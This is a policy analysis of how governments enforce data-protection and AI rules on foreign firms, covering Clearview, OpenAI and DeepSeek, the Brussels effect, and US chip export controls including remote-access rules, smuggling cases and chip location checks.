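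Regulators had more power over Clearview's European users than over the company itself. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the country's police authority 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the software. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch regulator banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies of "hefty fines" for working with it. These measures can stop European police from using the product, but they don't remove Europeans' faces from a database that police elsewhere can search.

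### The British ruling on jurisdiction

Clearview did contest the British fine. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the case is relevant to both laws. In May 2022 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview had no establishment or customers in the UK, as A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* points out. The ICO therefore had to rely on the law's monitoring provision.

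The First-tier Tribunal, which heard Clearview's appeal, overturned the fine in 2023. It accepted that the company's work was related to monitoring people in the UK, but held that the law did not cover services for foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The summary of its ruling in Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) contains three main conclusions:

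- Monitoring doesn't require a person to watch anyone. It can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone else can use it later to profile people.
- A company can be covered even if only its clients do the monitoring, because the GDPR applies to data processing "related to" monitoring.
- The GDPR's exclusion for activities outside EU law protects matters that states have reserved for themselves. It doesn't protect a private company simply because its clients are foreign states.

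The second conclusion makes the GDPR more like an output rule. Whether the law covers a company that supplies search results can depend on how its client uses them, even if the company never sought business in the country. The same could apply to a firm that sold an AI system for profiling people from their photographs.

The Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had jurisdiction. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the penalty should stand. Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than four years after the fine, the courts are still considering jurisdiction.

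The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three points in dispute: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the law. Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side, argues that Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court finds that it monitors people itself. On the third point, it argues that only governments can claim government immunity.

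Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). One likely reason is that a photograph from the internet doesn't usually show where its subject lives. If Clearview can't separate photographs of British residents from the rest, a British order could force it to change its product for every customer. That would make the order far more powerful than the fine, but the ICO would still have to get an American company to obey it.

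Campaigners and regulators have also turned to Clearview's executives. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The GDPR lets member states set criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some data protection offences. The managers could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator had earlier said it would examine whether it could hold them personally liable for directing the violations. As in the Lotus case, however, a state can arrest these executives only if they come within its reach, so those who stay at home face little risk of arrest.

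### Companies with business in Europe

Google and Meta can't ignore European regulators the way Clearview has, because both have large subsidiaries in Ireland and earn billions of euros from European advertisers. The Irish regulator fined Google €403 million in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026). Two months later, Italy fined Meta €805 million over access to photos and videos on Android phones, according to Euronews' *Italy fines Meta €805m for accessing Facebook Android photos* (2026).

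Large companies have also paid little of what regulators have fined them. By early 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises many American technology companies, had collected only about €20 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020. Most of the rest was under appeal, and under Irish law a fine isn't payable until a court has confirmed it or the appeals are over.

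An unpaid fine therefore means something different for each kind of company. Meta's lawyers can delay payment for years, but Meta has property in Ireland that the state could eventually seize, and it has to deal with the same regulator whenever it launches a product. Clearview can ignore the regulators' letters. Statistics that count both companies' fines as uncollected make the GDPR look weaker against large companies than it is.

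### OpenAI in Italy

OpenAI had European users but no EU establishment when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order to stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

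Some Italians bypassed the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the order. The Italians' output fell by about half during the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways to bypass internet restrictions rose at the same time. The order got OpenAI to make changes, but it was much less effective at keeping people away from ChatGPT.

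In November 2024 the Garante went further and fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that the company had no legal basis for training its models on personal data. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

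The reason was the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads any cross-border case. If a company has no EU establishment, every national regulator can act. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as an EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian fine.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court disagreed, relying on an EDPB opinion under which pending cases move to the new lead regulator when a company establishes itself in the EU. A case stays with the original regulator only if that regulator has already reached a final decision or an exception applies, such as an urgent need for temporary measures.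 Other national regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

OpenAI remained subject to the GDPR after it opened an office in Dublin. It became easier to fine, because it now had a European company and a regulator with a clear duty to supervise it. But it also chose that regulator, and the Irish authority has to take up the Italian allegations years after the events. ADVANT Nctm therefore calls the choice of country a "strategic lever" for AI companies.

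The AI Act avoids part of this problem for general-purpose models because only the Commission enforces its rules on them. A developer can't change its regulator by moving from Dublin to Paris. National authorities will enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems, so they could still disagree over which of them should act against a foreign hiring tool.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

When the Garante asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what it did with Italians' data, the company, unlike OpenAI, replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing the data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores.

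The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) answered that argument by pointing out that DeepSeek offered its app in the German app stores with a German description, and that people could use the app in German. This was enough to show that DeepSeek offered a service to people in the EU. The regulator objected that DeepSeek sent users' conversations, files and locations to China without showing that the data would have protection equivalent to that in the EU.

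In May 2025 the regulator told DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek refused. According to Matussek, in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, the regulator decided against a fine because it could not have enforced one in China. Instead, in June it reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using a procedure in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

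Both companies have subsidiaries in Ireland and could have removed the app within hours, but declined to. According to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the regulator could then complain through the platforms' own procedures and, if necessary, try an out-of-court settlement body. The law requires a platform to consider such a notice but not to agree with it.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should be judging if China protects personal data well enough. That is a difficult legal question, and an app store has neither the evidence nor the authority of a court. If platforms act on non-binding notices, an app could also become illegal in one EU country and remain available in another. These are good reasons for regulators to seek a binding order before asking an app store to remove an app, even though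 that takes longer.

South Korea got further with DeepSeek under its own data protection law. The company appointed a local representative in February 2025, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data, including what people typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores at the end of April.

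Market size can't explain the difference, since the EU market is much larger than South Korea's. DeepSeek may have found the Korean demands easier to meet. New consent forms and a revised policy satisfied the Korean regulator, whereas the Berlin regulator objected to the Chinese authorities' access to data, which no company in Hangzhou can change. A foreign company is more likely to comply when the regulator asks for something it can do.

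### How foreign websites reacted

The GDPR also affected companies that no regulator had contacted. Some American publishers blocked European readers when it took effect. For a local newspaper with few European readers, this cost less than hiring a lawyer. Jeff South reported for Nieman Lab in August 2018 that about a third of the 100 largest US newspapers had blocked Europeans, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. A British web developer had counted more than 1,000 American news sites that Europeans couldn't open.

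Other websites changed how they handled data. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) tracked how often more than 110,000 websites connected visitors' browsers to outside companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. These connections fell substantially, even on websites that the GDPR did not legally cover.

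The effect may not have lasted. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 leading websites from several parts of the world as an EU resident would see them. The number of outside technology companies per site fell by 15 per cent in the week after the GDPR took effect, but had recovered overall by the end of 2018. The decline persisted among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely.

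Neither study shows that websites fully complied with the GDPR, because a site can use fewer trackers and still lack a valid legal basis for the ones it keeps. Jens Frankenreiter (2022) found in *Cost-Based California Effects* that many American online services gave European and American users different written privacy terms. A company can easily add a paragraph that applies only to Europeans, while a change to the software behind a website may affect everyone.

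### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules in other countries because one product for everyone is cheaper than a separate European version. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules. The extra changes that Peukert and colleagues found are evidence of a de facto effect, while Frankenreiter's findings suggest that companies often don't apply EU rules elsewhere when they can separate their customers cheaply.

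Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the AI Act two years before the EU adopted it. They expected a de facto effect to depend on five conditions:

- The EU market is large and attractive to the multinational companies that sell AI.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce them.
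- Companies and customers don't respond to the extra cost by moving away or giving up the product.
- Keeping a separate version for Europe costs more than applying the EU rules everywhere.

They tentatively forecast both kinds of effect for parts of the AI Act. The de facto effect seemed particularly likely for large American technology companies with systems the Act classed as high-risk.

That part of the forecast can't yet be judged, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The delay counts against one of the forecast's assumptions, that the EU would put strict rules in place early and keep them. The European Commission also proposed simplifying the GDPR at the end of 2025. Companies have less reason to rebuild a product for the whole world if they think the European rule may soon change.

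General-purpose models offer some earlier evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Its safety commitments concern the model itself, which is usually the same in every country. But all three companies had published safety policies before the code existed, and California now requires something similar, so it's hard to know how much of their conduct is due to the EU. Meta refused to sign. It had already shown with the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 that a developer can use its licence to treat Europe separately.

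The de jure forecast, that other governments would adopt rules like the EU's, has done better in South Korea than in the United States. South Korea's AI law resembles EU rules in having a category of high-impact systems and a duty to appoint a local representative. California and New York chose narrower laws on the most advanced models, and the federal government withdrew its reporting requirement in 2025. EU-style rules have spread only partially, well short of worldwide adoption, which fits a forecast limited to parts of the Act.

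### From personal data to AI outputs

Clearview's unpaid fines suggest that AI regulators may achieve more by acting against a foreign firm's local clients than against the firm itself, as Sweden did when it penalized its police for using Clearview. OpenAI's changes in April 2023 show that a temporary block can quickly get a company to change its practices if it wants to keep its users.

The fifth of Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions helps predict which AI rules will spread. A developer can turn on a warning or a content filter only for European users. Training a separate model for Europe costs more than training one for everyone, so a rule about training data is more likely to affect the product everywhere. The developer could also keep the model out of Europe, as the American newspapers did with their websites.

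Personal data relates to an identifiable person, which gives the GDPR an advantage that AI laws often lack. Someone who suspects Clearview has a photograph of them can ask the company for a copy and use the reply as evidence in a complaint. An applicant in Spain can ask the Berlin employer what it did with her application, and the answer may lead her to the Singapore firm.

An AI output such as a false news article or malicious code can harm people across a country without containing anyone's personal data or showing which model produced it. Even if investigators recognise the model, thousands of people may be running copies. The machine-readable marks that the EU now requires will identify some content as AI-generated, but a person who runs an open-weight model can remove the software that adds them. If a regulator can't trace an output to a provider or deployer, it can't fine anyone, however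 widely the law applies.

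## What export controls show about reaching AI through chips

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, which are much easier to trace than AI outputs. The United States has relied on this since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. Its export controls apply to chips made in Taiwan, servers sold in Malaysia and, since November 2026, foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

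### How US law follows a product abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which continue to apply after a product leaves the United States. The regulations cover "reexports", in which a product moves from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, including a change of user or use. A Malaysian company that sells an American AI chip to a buyer in China therefore needs permission from BIS, even if no American takes part in the sale.

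Under the de minimis rule, a product made abroad generally comes under US export regulations if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran. For some sensitive items the limit is zero. If a foreign machine sells for $300,000 and contains $60,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20 per cent, and the seller could normally send it to most countries without a US licence.

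The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts. It covers certain foreign-made items if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they are made in a factory whose major equipment is such a product. Coverage also depends on the type of product, the destination and the buyer. Nearly every advanced chip has such a link to American technology, because designers use software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, and factories use machines from companies such as Applied Materials. In 2020 BIS used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

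The legal basis is unusual because jurisdiction rests on the American origin of the technology, not on territory, a company's nationality or effects in the United States. When the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, the European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality.

That objection is still reasonable, but it doesn't help a company that depends on American suppliers. BIS can put foreign firms on its Entity List, which bars others from sending them controlled items without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that, under one version of the foreign direct product rule, foundries, which make chips for other companies, need a licence to supply certain Chinese designers on the list. Clearview could ignore European fines because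 it needed nothing from Europe, but TSMC needs American tools to run its most advanced factories.

BIS can also attach licence conditions that affect what a buyer does after delivery. A related programme for trusted foreign data centres checks their physical security and cybersecurity in advance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. American exporters can then ship chips to an approved data centre without applying for a licence each time.

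### One chip from design to data centre

Suppose a Swiss company designs an AI chip using American software. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into servers. A data-centre operator in Malaysia buys the servers and rents them to a Chinese AI company. US law can apply at every step, although no American company sells the chip.

| Step | Why US law applies |
|---|---|
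| The Swiss company obtains design software | The software is American |
| TSMC makes the chip | The chip is a direct product of American technology |
| The manufacturer sends servers to Malaysia | Advanced chips need a licence for Malaysia |
| The Malaysian operator plans to serve the Chinese company | Anyone supplying the chips needs a licence if they know about the plan and the amount of computing power is large |
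| The operator takes on the Chinese company later | The change of use can count as a transfer, for which the operator needs a licence |

TSMC has to investigate its customers because a chip designer might be buying for someone else. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that Huawei had used shell companies to order more than 2 million pieces of silicon for its AI chips, and that TSMC had made them.

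BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this is to deal with a designer that BIS has approved. The November 2026 rule removed some of the other ways for designers in certain countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

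The de minimis rule would not help the server manufacturer. As Morrison Foerster points out, the new control on data centres sets no minimum share of American content, so it still covers an American chip after someone builds it into a foreign server.

### From the first controls to the rules now in force

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
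| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits and extends them to Chinese companies' units abroad |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule creates worldwide licensing and a control on model weights |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds five countries and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

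The 2022 limits allowed chips designed to fall just below them. Nvidia made a version of its H100 for China, the H800, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3. BIS extended the limits to the H800 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought.

The Biden administration tried to control where advanced AI developed worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners faced few restrictions, most other countries faced caps on how many chips they could buy, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely cut off from the chips.

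The framework also added the first American export control on model weights. It required a licence to send most countries the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This made sense because a country that can't buy chips could still benefit from them by obtaining a finished model, but the rule exempted open-weight models.

Nobody ever had to comply with these provisions. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and US partners and allies. The November 2026 repeal removed the category for model weights, so the United States no longer has a general export control designed for them. It can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access.

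Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule also created an accidental gap. Since November 2023, Chinese companies had needed licences to obtain advanced chips for their units in other countries. The rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, so companies asked whether it still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS didn't confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies had obtained abroad by then (NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*), and the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using them.

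The Trump administration meanwhile allowed some direct sales to China. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The conditions, according to the law firm Pillsbury, are that an independent US laboratory tests a sample of the chips, shipments to China and Macau don't exceed half of the quantity sold for use in the United States, and the buyer has procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

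Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology. A company that rents a chip in another country receives none of these. It sends data to the chip, runs its own software there and downloads the result, which may be a trained model. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman quoted in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), described this as "simply renting what they can't buy". The chip never moves, so the rental might not count as an export.

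In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because carrying the training data was quicker than sending it over the internet. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to take the finished model home.

BIS tried to close the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The text is narrower, because it requires a licence to supply the chips or change their use, not for each rental.

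"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The new limit is therefore about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With the usual eight chips each, the 300 servers in Malaysia would have held about 2,400 chips. If those were H100s, that would be roughly three times the new limit.

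Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

The rule should make large rentals much harder, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres or rent through a firm with no obvious Chinese owner. The rule concerns data centres overseas, while Gottheimer's proposed Cloud Security Act addresses rentals from American cloud companies, mainly by allowing them to report suspected misuse voluntarily. Voluntary reporting is weaker than the compulsory identity checks for foreign customers in President Biden's 2023 order.

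BIS has also put pressure on the countries where these data centres are. Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion to China, now requires a licence. American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier files reports. The Commerce Department has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

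### How many chips reach China

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because the people who know the true figure have reason to hide it. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI reports a much larger figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be 750,000 to 1 million chips if each accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

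The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, since one covers a single year and the other has no stated period. Both suggest that prosecutors have caught only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. If each chip cost about $30,000, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the think tank's median estimate for 2024.

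A larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and the defendants set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones had left.

Politicians have also accused the government of failing to enforce its own rules. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* quotes Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman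 of the Senate Intelligence Committee, calling the case "just the tip of the iceberg".

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China. He blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain, according to *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* (Touchberry, 2026). Nvidia often sells to server makers, which sell to distributors and cloud companies, so it may not know where a chip ends up. It also has little financial reason to find out unless the law requires it.

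### Checking where a chip is

One response is to have the chip help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because otherwise a different machine in Malaysia could answer in its place.

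Dummy servers wouldn't pass this test, but the test has other limits. If a smuggler disconnected a chip, the test would show that it was missing but not where it had gone. Chips sold before the system existed might not support it. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where it should be, so checking its location wouldn't stop the company from using it remotely. Negotiators might also use hardware checks to verify an international agreement, but those checks would have to show more than a chip's location.

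Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Faisal reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains language on remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
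- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, after giving partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill by then, so none of the three was law. The House had passed a separate Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS clearer authority over rented chips. That authority would still be useful, since a future administration could repeal the November rule and a court could find that BIS had exceeded its powers.

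On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that foreign customers that rent out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

### Whether the controls buy time

China's own data centres are the best evidence that it lacks chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. If both sites worked equally efficiently, a training run that took one month at Colossus 2 would take more than 14 months at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips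 use more energy for the same work.

This fits the view that controls slow rivals down, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap the controls caused, since Huawei might have trailed Nvidia anyway. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment probably matter more to Huawei's output than the ban on Nvidia's chips, because ASML is the only company that makes the machines used for the most advanced chips and the Dutch government has never let it ship them to China. Comparing two sites also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or rented abroad.

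Chinese models are closer to American ones than the Horinger comparison would suggest. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a 14-fold shortage would delay a developer by nearly four years, but Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Rented and smuggled chips, better algorithms and distillation each explain some of the difference. The controls seem to have reduced Chinese developers' hardware more than they have extended American developers' lead. Even a few months' lead may still help a government fix vulnerable software before a rival can exploit it.

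Critics reply that controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American technology. Talking Points Memo cites Huang's argument that blocking Nvidia would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese products that can now do much of the same work. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but some evidence supports the claim. DeepSeek, which was buying Nvidia's H800s three years earlier, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

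Switching to a new kind of chip is usually easier for answering users' questions than for training a leading model, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for both. China was also subsidising its own chip industry well before October 2022. The controls have probably increased demand for Huawei's chips more than its ability to make them, at least while the equipment restrictions hold. Selling China more H200s might slow the switch to Huawei's chips, but it would also ease the shortage that the controls are supposed to create.

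The objection about allies is stronger. Protests from US partners helped end the AI Diffusion Rule within four months, and the November rule puts new burdens on five friendly countries. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The MATCH Act could cause more friction, because ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. China has also called the proposed restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

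Some Americans also oppose the bills. The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a defence bill without measures that would hurt the American AI chip industry. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil have reason to worry because US chip policy has changed direction several times in two years. If they conclude that American supplies are unreliable, Huawei becomes more attractive even if its chips are worse.

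### Access to computing and control over models

The controls have worked best for the most advanced chipmaking machines, which have one supplier, in a country that cooperates with the United States. They have worked less well for finished chips, which pass through many resellers, and for chips rented remotely, because there is no shipment to inspect. The control on model weights would have been even harder to enforce, since weights are easy to copy. A small country would struggle to impose even the kind of control that worked for the machines, since few other countries have a supplier that the whole industry needs.

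Export controls also do little to control how a model behaves. The published conditions for H200 licences concern the chips' performance, the number sold and who can use them. A company that meets all of them can still train a model that leaks personal data or helps people write malicious code. BIS could in principle require safety tests as a condition of a chip licence, but it would then need to inspect models as well as customers. In the hiring case, the United States could decide whether the data centre in Norway gets its chips, but that decision would not help the applicant in Spain find out why the tool ranked her near the bottom or challenge the result.

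## Making a foreign provider comply, and resistance from its home government

To make the Singapore firm explain its ranking, a government would have to pressure the firm or the companies it depends on.

Recent British figures show how hard it can be to make a foreign provider comply. The Online Safety Act requires online services with UK users to limit illegal content and keep children away from pornography. By October 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies, totalling more than £7 million. Two of the companies had paid, and Ofcom had received £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Much of the early enforcement concerned small services, most of them based abroad, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee.

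### Six kinds of pressure

Many laws require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, which helps mainly when the company intends to cooperate. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative of a general-purpose model provider must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. This alerts the Office to the suspected breach but leaves it without a local contact when it needs to respond. A company can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative, or hire a small agency with no influence over its products.

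Brazil has put more pressure on representatives. In August 2024 the social network X closed its Brazilian office, saying Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative over orders to block accounts. Moraes then ordered X blocked nationwide because it no longer had a representative.

A regulator can seize assets only if the company has some in the country. According to Griffiths, Ofcom would normally get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If there is nothing in Britain to seize, Ofcom has to find people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some companies make this harder by incorporating in places where the public register reveals little about them.

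Money that local customers owe a provider can also be an asset. A German authority might be able to seize the Berlin employer's payment before it reached the firm in Singapore, but the firm could avoid this by asking for payment in advance. In Brazil, Moraes took about $3.3 million from the accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk also controls. Taking Starlink's money was effective but hard to justify, because Starlink had different shareholders and had not committed the breach.

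A government can avoid having to pursue a provider's assets abroad by placing duties on domestic deployers. It could prohibit the Berlin employer from using a ranking unless the Singapore firm had provided test results and agreed to answer applicants' questions. The firm would then have to cooperate or lose its client. This works only if a domestic business uses the system and the authorities know it does. An employee who pastes applications into a chatbot from a personal account is hard to detect, and a person who uses a foreign image generator at home may have no deployer's duties.

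Public procurement bans need no foreign cooperation, because a government is only refusing to buy something itself. They matter most to companies that sell to police forces, hospitals or armies. Trade agreements limit these bans. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement generally prevents members, including the EU and the United States, from discriminating against each other's suppliers in the contracts it covers. China is not a member, which made it easier for the EU to exclude Chinese companies from large public contracts for medical devices in 2025. A banned AI model can still enter government through a contractor that builds it into another product, unless the contract requires the contractor to name its suppliers.

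Restrictions on app stores and payments depend on a few large companies that usually have local offices. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment and advertising companies stop serving a site, but Griffiths describes several limits:

- The site must still be breaking its duties, so it can avoid an order by blocking British users and may reopen later.
- Failure to pay a fine is not enough on its own.
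- An urgent interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one.
- It isn't clear when an order can cover mirror sites, which are copies at new addresses, without another court hearing.

Ofcom wants Parliament to consider loosening all four limits. Orders for unpaid fines would help against a site that had introduced age checks but refused to pay fines for past breaches, though they would do little to one that had already given up its British users. Companies can avoid app stores by offering their service through a web browser, and avoid banks by accepting cryptocurrency.

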